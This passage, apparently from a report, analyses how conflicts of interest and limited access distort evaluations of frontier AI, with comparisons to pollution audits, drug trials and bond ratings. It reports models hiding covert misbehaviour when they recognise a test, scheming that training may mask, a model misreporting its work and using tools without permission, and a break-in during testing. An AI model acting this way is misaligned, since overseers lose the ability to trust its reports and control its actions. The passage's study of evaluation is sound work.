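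Money cannot always make up for a shortage of time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

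Those limits matter because agents are slow. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 19.2 minutes per task at its highest setting. At that speed, eight attempts at each of 165 tasks would take 422 hours, or nearly 18 days, if the evaluator ran them one after another. Running many at once would solve this, but a shared connection with a usage limit may not allow it.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to build a harness for the new model, design new tests or repeat failed ones. More time would help, but it could delay the release, and the developer might meanwhile change the model so much that the results no longer apply to it.

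### Levels of access

The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, ranging from querying a model and reading its output (black-box access) to examining and altering its internal workings (white-box access). Each level includes the access below it. They matched the levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, though this match is their own interpretation.

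| Access level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, including versions without safety training or filters; read its written reasoning | Instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, details of its safeguards | Obvious weaknesses, and dangerous abilities that good prompting can bring out |
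| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the evaluator's data; see the probability of each possible next token; see how safety filters respond | Methods of the company's own tests; settings for tools | Abilities that further training can bring out; how well safeguards withstand a targeted attack |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and alter the model's internal states; train it towards any goal | Full reports and transcripts of internal tests; a detailed breakdown of training data | Hidden abilities, deliberate underperformance, and whether the company's own results hold up |

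AL1 and AL2 come with at least 20 business days, and AL3 with more. The authors thought frontier companies could already provide AL2. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The difference between AL1 and AL2 can be large. Safety training may make a model refuse a dangerous question that it could otherwise answer. An evaluator with AL1 can query a version without that training, if the developer supplies one, but has to find the right prompts. With AL2, the evaluator can train the model on examples of the dangerous task and measure how well it then performs. This better shows what someone could do with a stolen copy or with a service that lets customers train the model.

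Deeper access also helps with models that can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's model o3, which sometimes took covert actions, meaning it misbehaved and hid it. When researchers removed the passages in its written reasoning that mentioned being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The ordinary test had therefore missed much of the misbehaviour. The researchers could not have found this by only querying the model, because they had to edit its reasoning while it worked.

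Written reasoning does not reveal everything either. When Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but the written reasoning mentioned this in only 0.8%. These methods are new, and finding a pattern in a model's internal states does not prove that the pattern affects behaviour. The editing experiment is better evidence because it changed one thing and measured the result. Apollo conducts evaluations and wants deeper access for its own work, but both companies' findings support its argument that evaluators miss something important if they can only query a model.

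### The limits of testing the final version

Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before release, when its training is complete or nearly complete. A harmful tendency that appeared earlier in training may no longer be visible.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A test of the final version could miss scheming if the model's reasoning was too hard to interpret and it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it. Apollo thinks there may be a period during training when scheming is easier to see.

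Suppose that halfway through training, a model's written reasoning shows that it is giving graders the answers they want to protect some other goal. The developer notices and trains it on examples of more acceptable reasoning, and the worrying passages disappear. The training may have removed the goal, or only the passages that revealed it. If it removed only the passages, an evaluator testing the finished model might find nothing, even after trying many prompts. Each correction may be reasonable, but a long series of them could select for models that look safe, whether or not they are.

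Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate versions of the model, which would catch the tendency while it was still visible. They could also inspect the training data to see whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and review the developer's record of what went wrong during training and how the developer responded. This would take unusually deep access, because how a company trains its models is among its most valuable secrets. But the work could run alongside training, so it wouldn't have to delay a release.

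The case for these assessments is still mostly theoretical. Apollo says that it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen scheming emerge outside experiments. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself.

A more immediate problem is that a model can do harm before its release. Developers run models during training and internal tests, and their staff may use them for other work. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The break-in at Hugging Face supports his point, since it happened during testing. An evaluation that begins a week before release is too late to prevent such an incident.

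AISI has suggested testing a model at intervals throughout its life, starting when it first outperforms earlier models during training and continuing after release. Evaluators would test it again if the developer connected it to new tools, such as web search, or let customers train it on their own data. They would also test it again if outside researchers found better ways to bring out its abilities, because a model can become more dangerous even if its developer has not changed it.

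## How can a company's stake distort the evaluation of its own model?

A company that tests its own model can start during training, pay for long runs and examine the model's internal states. It also chooses the tests, the harness and the version of the model, and decides what to publish and when. Each decision can bias the results in the company's favour even if every number it publishes is accurate. A company that never lies about a flaw may therefore still have a low r, the chance that it reports a flaw it has found.

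### The choice of tests

Suppose two equally good models each win on 10 of 20 benchmarks. Each developer can publish accurate results for only the 10 that its own model won, so each model will appear to beat the other on every test.

Developers also write some of their own safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's evidence included a test it had built after the break-in at Hugging Face. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

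OpenAI probably wasn't trying to bury the incident, since it built this test. But it also trained the model being tested, and a model can learn to avoid one well-known mistake without becoming more trustworthy in general. OpenAI's summary mentions the missing safeguards only for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Astra had them switched on, they may explain part of the improvement.

### The choice of harness

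ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize foundation, puts models into unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, and they have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the test in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

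ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups and reports results for the September model. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort.

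| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns are legitimate because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. People choosing between companies' models need the standard harness figure, but those who have already decided to build on OpenAI's service would learn more from the adapter figure.

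OpenAI had argued for the second approach two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes why the company's researchers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on a set of simple games. The researchers found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

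This shows what a developer's knowledge can add, and ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. But OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was disappointing. Companies have much less reason to investigate a score that is surprisingly high. If they correct only the errors that lower their scores, their results will be biased upwards even though every correction is justified.

The more serious risk is a comparison that mixes the two harnesses. On the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, a gain of about 55 percentage points. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% on the other harness would show a gain of 92 points, 37 of which came from the change of harness. OpenAI's summary at the top of its launch announcement gave the 99.9% without mentioning a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*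 points out that ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so readers could find the lower one. If only OpenAI could run the test, readers would have had no outside source for that score.

When a test measures dangerous abilities, a company usually benefits from a low score instead, because it makes the model easier to release. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on harness and effort. On a hacking test, a company could publish a score from the bottom of such a range, describe its settings accurately and still badly mislead readers about the risk. It therefore helps to check whether the company gave its model the same tools, memory and budget in its safety tests as in the tests it advertises.

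### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard on which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A developer could see each version's score before deciding which to publish.

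Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Each score is then the same true level plus some noise, which depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent for each version, each score has a 2.275% chance of being more than two standard deviations above the true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 is that high is 1 − 0.97725<sup>27</sup>, or about 46%. Even if nobody tampers with the votes, the highest of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true level.

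How many points this adds depends on how noisy the scores are, which can be estimated in two ways. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the leaderboard twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimated in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would imply a standard deviation of about 5 if the versions were equally good.

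| Versions tested | Average error of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, if one standard deviation is 11 | In points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten versions. Even a 22-point lead reflects a small difference in quality, since the leading model would win only about 53% of votes against the other. But it can be enough to pass several rivals on a crowded leaderboard.

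The same effect can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose each of 27 versions misbehaves on 2% of prompts, and the company tests each on a fresh set of 500. A typical version will misbehave about 10 times, but the best of the 27 only about 4 times. If the company reports only the best result, it will understate the rate of misbehavior by more than half.

Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer also tends to find a better model, and only part of its lead is luck. The noise in the scores may not be independent either. On a fixed benchmark, every version answers the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores together, and less of the noise affects which version scores highest.

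### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues drew on about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified the private versions in a smaller sample of about 5,800 battles collected in early 2025. Besides Meta's 27, they found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate vision leaderboard.

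The researchers could not see the private versions' final scores, so their evidence shows that Meta had the opportunity to publish a lucky version, but not how much Meta gained from it. Many of the researchers, including the first author, worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after noticing that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than the big companies' models.

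LMArena replied that the paper greatly exaggerated the effect. Its best objection was to a simulation in which testing 10 versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The size of that gain depended on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and LMArena called their choice arbitrary. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence, but the 17-point gap between them is well within the margins of error, as LMArena said. That doesn't refute the paper's main argument, because a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes the best of many scores.

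LMArena also denied having a secret policy. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it also defended testing before release, arguing that if this helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

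Whether it is positive depends on what readers take the score to mean. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them. Noise alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. A company can therefore gain a real lead on Arena by choosing the version voters like best, even if its other tests give no reason to prefer it.

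Meta took this further with Llama 4. It entered a version that LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard separately. The original score may have been accurate, but it belonged to a different model from the one people could download.

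Developers can also train on data from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this result is weak evidence about human votes because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and leaderboard rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that such training can raise a score on a similar test, but not how far it would move a model up the leaderboard.

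Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or hide the score. If a model was tested privately first, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

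New votes help because the luck that got a version chosen doesn't carry over to them. If Arena pools 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, an error of 10 points should shrink to about 5. But new votes don't correct the score of a version that a company chose or trained to please voters, because new voters will tend to like it for the same reasons.

### Silence and timing

AI companies leave a good deal out of what they publish about their models, a problem also familiar from drug trials. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed account) on each of seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working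 conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They searched for outside work on each topic, so an outside study was usually included because it had tested something, while a developer's report could score zero for every topic it skipped. The scores also don't measure whether the tests were good or whether developers reported better results than outsiders did.

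The decline in reporting over time is harder to explain away. Reports on environmental costs averaged 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 but only 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Many developers stopped reporting these costs after developers had shown they could. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

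Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofit developers. One said that environmental impact had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said of bias that "it's something we downplay", given the political climate. The same person said that developers often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. By contrast, developers reported most consistently on sensitive content such as hate speech, where a bad answer can embarrass the company.

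Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the gaps in developers' evaluations. In reports published at release, companies and nonprofit developers had the same average score, 0.56. AI2, the nonprofit that Lambert thought could offer both trust and performance, averaged 0.60, below OpenAI at 0.74 and Google at 1.30. One interviewee suggested that nonprofits evaluate less because they have fewer resources. Reliable methods for evaluating privacy and working conditions are also scarce. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a model for bias, but they need the developer to tell them how much energy the model's training used, how many people labelled its data and what those people were paid.

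The timing of results can mislead people even if a company eventually publishes everything. A new model gets most of its attention at launch, before most outsiders can test it. By the time Arena removes the label "preliminary" from a score, the developer may have been advertising that score for weeks.

A company can also choose when to stop testing. Suppose a model should fail a safety test, but noise gives it a 30% chance of passing each time. If the company makes small changes after each failure and stops at the first pass, it has an 83% chance of getting a pass within five attempts, even if the changes do nothing. If it publishes only the pass, readers can't tell how many failures came before it.

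### The case for company testing

Despite these problems, some important tests are practical only for the developer. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. OpenAI also says it monitors the model's full activity, including its written reasoning. Outsiders who get access just before release are too late to do either.

Companies also sometimes publish findings that are bad for business. In August 2026, OpenAI said after internal tests that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model has critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A company intent on releasing the model could have treated the uncertain result as a pass.

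One striking case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor in two areas of OpenAI's internal tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on without asking for permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

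This is evidence that OpenAI looks for serious flaws and will give up a product because of them. An outside evaluator with a few days' access might well have missed the dishonesty, since detecting it requires comparing the model's actions with its statements to the user.

However, OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to release the model. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have harmed the company far more than a delay. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Zeff called the decision a "rare case" of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Such decisions might be rare because few models fail these tests or because companies seldom act on the failures, and one cancelled release is not enough evidence to tell which.

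### Reading a company's report

A reader can usually believe the individual numbers a company reports, at least for a public model on a public test, because outsiders can rerun the test and a false figure would embarrass the company. A high score is stronger evidence of what the model can do than a low one, which may only reflect a small budget or a poor harness. Unfavorable results are more convincing than favorable ones, because the company had a reason to leave the unfavorable ones out.

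A company's ranking of its own model against others is fair only if the models had similar harnesses, budgets and numbers of attempts, and if the company chose the tests before it saw the scores. If it tested many versions of its model, readers also need to know how many, and whether the published score came from the tests used to choose the version or from new tests.

When an outsider gets a lower score than the company, the company may have inflated its model's score or the outsider may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, and the gap alone doesn't show which. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are unusually informative because ARC Prize ran the same model both ways and published the settings.

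When a company publishes no test result for its model, it is hard to tell whether the model has a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 models have a serious bias problem, and that companies test half of the models in each group. They publish every good result but only 30% of the bad ones. That leaves 250 sound models and 425 biased ones without a published result, so a model without one has a 63% chance of being biased, compared with 50% across all models. The difference is small because many of these models were never tested. If companies had to test every model but could still choose whether to publish, every sound model would have a published result, and a missing result would always mean a bad one.

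## What do other industries show about who pays the evaluator?

A company that brings in an outside evaluator gives up some control over its results, but it keeps much of that control if it chooses and pays the evaluator. AI evaluation is so new that there is little evidence on how much this changes the findings. In other industries, companies have paid their own auditors and testers for decades, and researchers have measured the effect in several of those industries, once in a randomised experiment.

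### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996. Each plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams need relevant degrees and must be recertified every two years, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose certification. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the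 readings they reported.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. The other 233 plants faced a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
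- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some control plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The percentages below follow from their estimates.

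| Share of readings | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from the pool and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors at control plants found and reported about 35% of violations (15.5 ÷ 44.3), compared with about 86% at plants under the new system (33.1 ÷ 38.5). These percentages are rough estimates of d × r in the earlier model. They can't isolate r, because an auditor who never took a reading hadn't found a violation to report.

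Many of the false readings were just low enough to pass. For airborne particles, auditors at control plants reported 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

The difference was not due to more honest firms joining the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system.

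Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at control plants. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of punishment, since it rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for readings slightly above the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time for readings over ten times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty control plants account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

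The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant in the treatment group got random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee, the checks and the accuracy bonus together. The higher fee alone probably does not explain the improvement. Proper measurement cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor with no fear of checks would usually have earned more by keeping the extra money and inventing the readings as before.

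Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately. They expected the parts to work best together, because auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose them, even with random checks, and a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody checks the auditor's work.

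### Drug studies and credit ratings

The evidence from medicine is observational, but it covers far more studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship mattered.

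Sloppy methods did not explain the gap. By the usual checks, sponsored studies were no more prone to bias than the others, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said sponsors can influence results through how they frame questions and design studies, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017). For example, a carefully run trial can still compare a new drug with a weak alternative.

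Companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they already expect to work. This would produce more favourable results even if every trial were fair, so part of the gap may not be due to bias. It is a weaker explanation for the mismatch between results and conclusions.

Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison because one agency changed who paid. A bond rating estimates how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until it began charging issuers, then rose by about 20% of a rating category, which eliminated the difference. The increase saved an issuer about $51,000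 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change.

The published version of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), adds that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

Bonsall (2014) explains the higher ratings differently in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, arguing that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted defaults more accurately and earlier, relative to the ratings of agencies that charged investors. More optimistic ratings were also associated with higher future profits for the issuers.

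Both studies could be partly right. Taking the issuer's money may have raised an agency's technical capacity while also giving it a reason to issue generous ratings. Jiang and colleagues' finding about risky bonds is consistent with both explanations, since private information may also be most useful for those bonds. Their finding about high fees is harder to explain by better information alone.

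S&P's later record is a reason not to rely on an evaluator's promises. In 2006 the company called it a "central tenet" that issuers' fees should not influence its ratings, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*. In 2015 it agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over inflated ratings of mortgage-related securities. S&P did not admit wrongdoing, but it acknowledged that business concerns had partly shaped its rating models, PBS reported.

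Charging investors instead of the rated company may only replace one bias with another, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors are likely to favour their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

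### How honest evaluators become biased

Some Gujarati auditors must have known that their readings were false. But people can also be biased while believing they are being fair. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a study of financial auditors, calls this "moral seduction". People who want a particular conclusion notice the evidence for it and judge the evidence against it more harshly, usually without realising it.

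Small concessions can then build up. Suppose an auditor lets a client use an accounting method at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. After a few years the auditor may be approving accounts that clearly break the rules. Objecting also risks losing the client immediately, while a lawsuit over bad accounts would come later, if at all. The firm may care about its reputation, but the partner in charge of the audit may care more about keeping the client.

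*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether professional auditors' decisions depend on who they work for. The 139 participants, all from one of the four largest American accounting firms, reviewed five hypothetical cases in which the rules left room for judgement. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but no money was at stake, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have alerted the auditors to the risk of bias.

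In a second experiment, volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company and then gave a private estimate of its value. The researchers paid them extra if this estimate came close to that of a panel of experts, who had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' advisers still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had influenced them, the two groups reported effects that added up to only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

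Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, and the form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. With only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the form of payment. But it suggests that working for one side can be enough to bias someone, even if the fee doesn't depend on the answer.

These experiments are small and use hypothetical cases, and accountants disputed how well their results apply to real audits. Moore and Tetlock's own review found only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. One critic, Nelson, wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The Gujarat experiment later gave stronger evidence that changing auditors'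 incentives changes their findings, though for a simpler kind of audit.

### How much of this applies to AI?

In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again with the same equipment. AI evaluations often have no agreed true value to check against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators use different scoring rules and different ideas of what counts as a dangerous ability, and often never state what would make a model fail. Many results depend on private prompts or poorly documented settings, and the developer may change the model during the test. A different result from a second evaluator therefore would not show that the first was biased.

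Few people are qualified to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of leading models. A check by another member of such a small field is less independent than it looks, because the two evaluators may share methods and funders. There are also few evaluations to check. If an evaluator tests ten models a year and someone repeats 20% of its work, the two resulting comparisons are too few to reveal a moderate bias, whereas the main comparison in Gujarat drew on more than 2,000 readings.

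This makes bias harder to prove in AI, but not less likely. The auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's study judged cases that the rules did not settle, and AI evaluators face many such cases. For example, they have to decide whether a strange answer counts as deception, or whether a model that failed would have succeeded with better tools. An evaluator who hopes to work with the developer again could favor the developer in each of these decisions without reporting anything false.

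Bonuses for accuracy would work badly in AI evaluation. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to use the same methods, and both teams would earn the bonus if both missed the same flaw. A second team could still check the parts of an evaluation that have a definite answer, by rerunning a fixed set of tasks on the same version of the model or regrading the saved records. But it could not easily tell whether the first team had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

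When there is no known true value to check an evaluator's report against, someone could create one. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, someone could train a known flaw into a test model and see which evaluators find and report it. However, an evaluator who finds planted flaws might still miss natural ones, and one who reports a flaw in a test model might be less frank about a client's product.

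Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer is more promising, because it doesn't require a true value to check results against. It removes the reward for being known as lenient, even when nobody can prove leniency. Random assignment would be difficult, though, because a group that specialises in biological risks can't simply replace one that studies deception. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as AI evaluators often do.

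Changing who pays would not be enough to make AI evaluators independent, because developers also control access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to protect future access. A plant in the Gujarat trial had to use its assigned auditor, but an AI developer can usually refuse an evaluator, whoever pays. Brundage and colleagues discuss funding from insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but they recommend more research rather than any one funding source because evidence on the alternatives is scarce.

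It also matters where pooled money comes from. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, philanthropies and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that promotes independent evaluation. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement in the oil, tobacco or drug industries. The paper documents these ties but does not show that they have changed any finding, and the studies of sponsored drug trials and bond ratings concern much more direct payments. But fixed fees did not make the advisers in the second experiment neutral, so an unconditional grant from a charity may not remove every bias either.

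Two practical lessons transfer most easily to AI. First, a fee that doesn't cover the cost of proper testing encourages superficial work, and testing an AI model can cost far more than sampling a plant's wastewater. Second, more honest evaluations may change few models unless a regulator or a large customer acts on the results. The Gujarati plants that cleaned up were mainly those with reason to fear the regulator.

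## What can government evaluators afford, and to whom do they answer?

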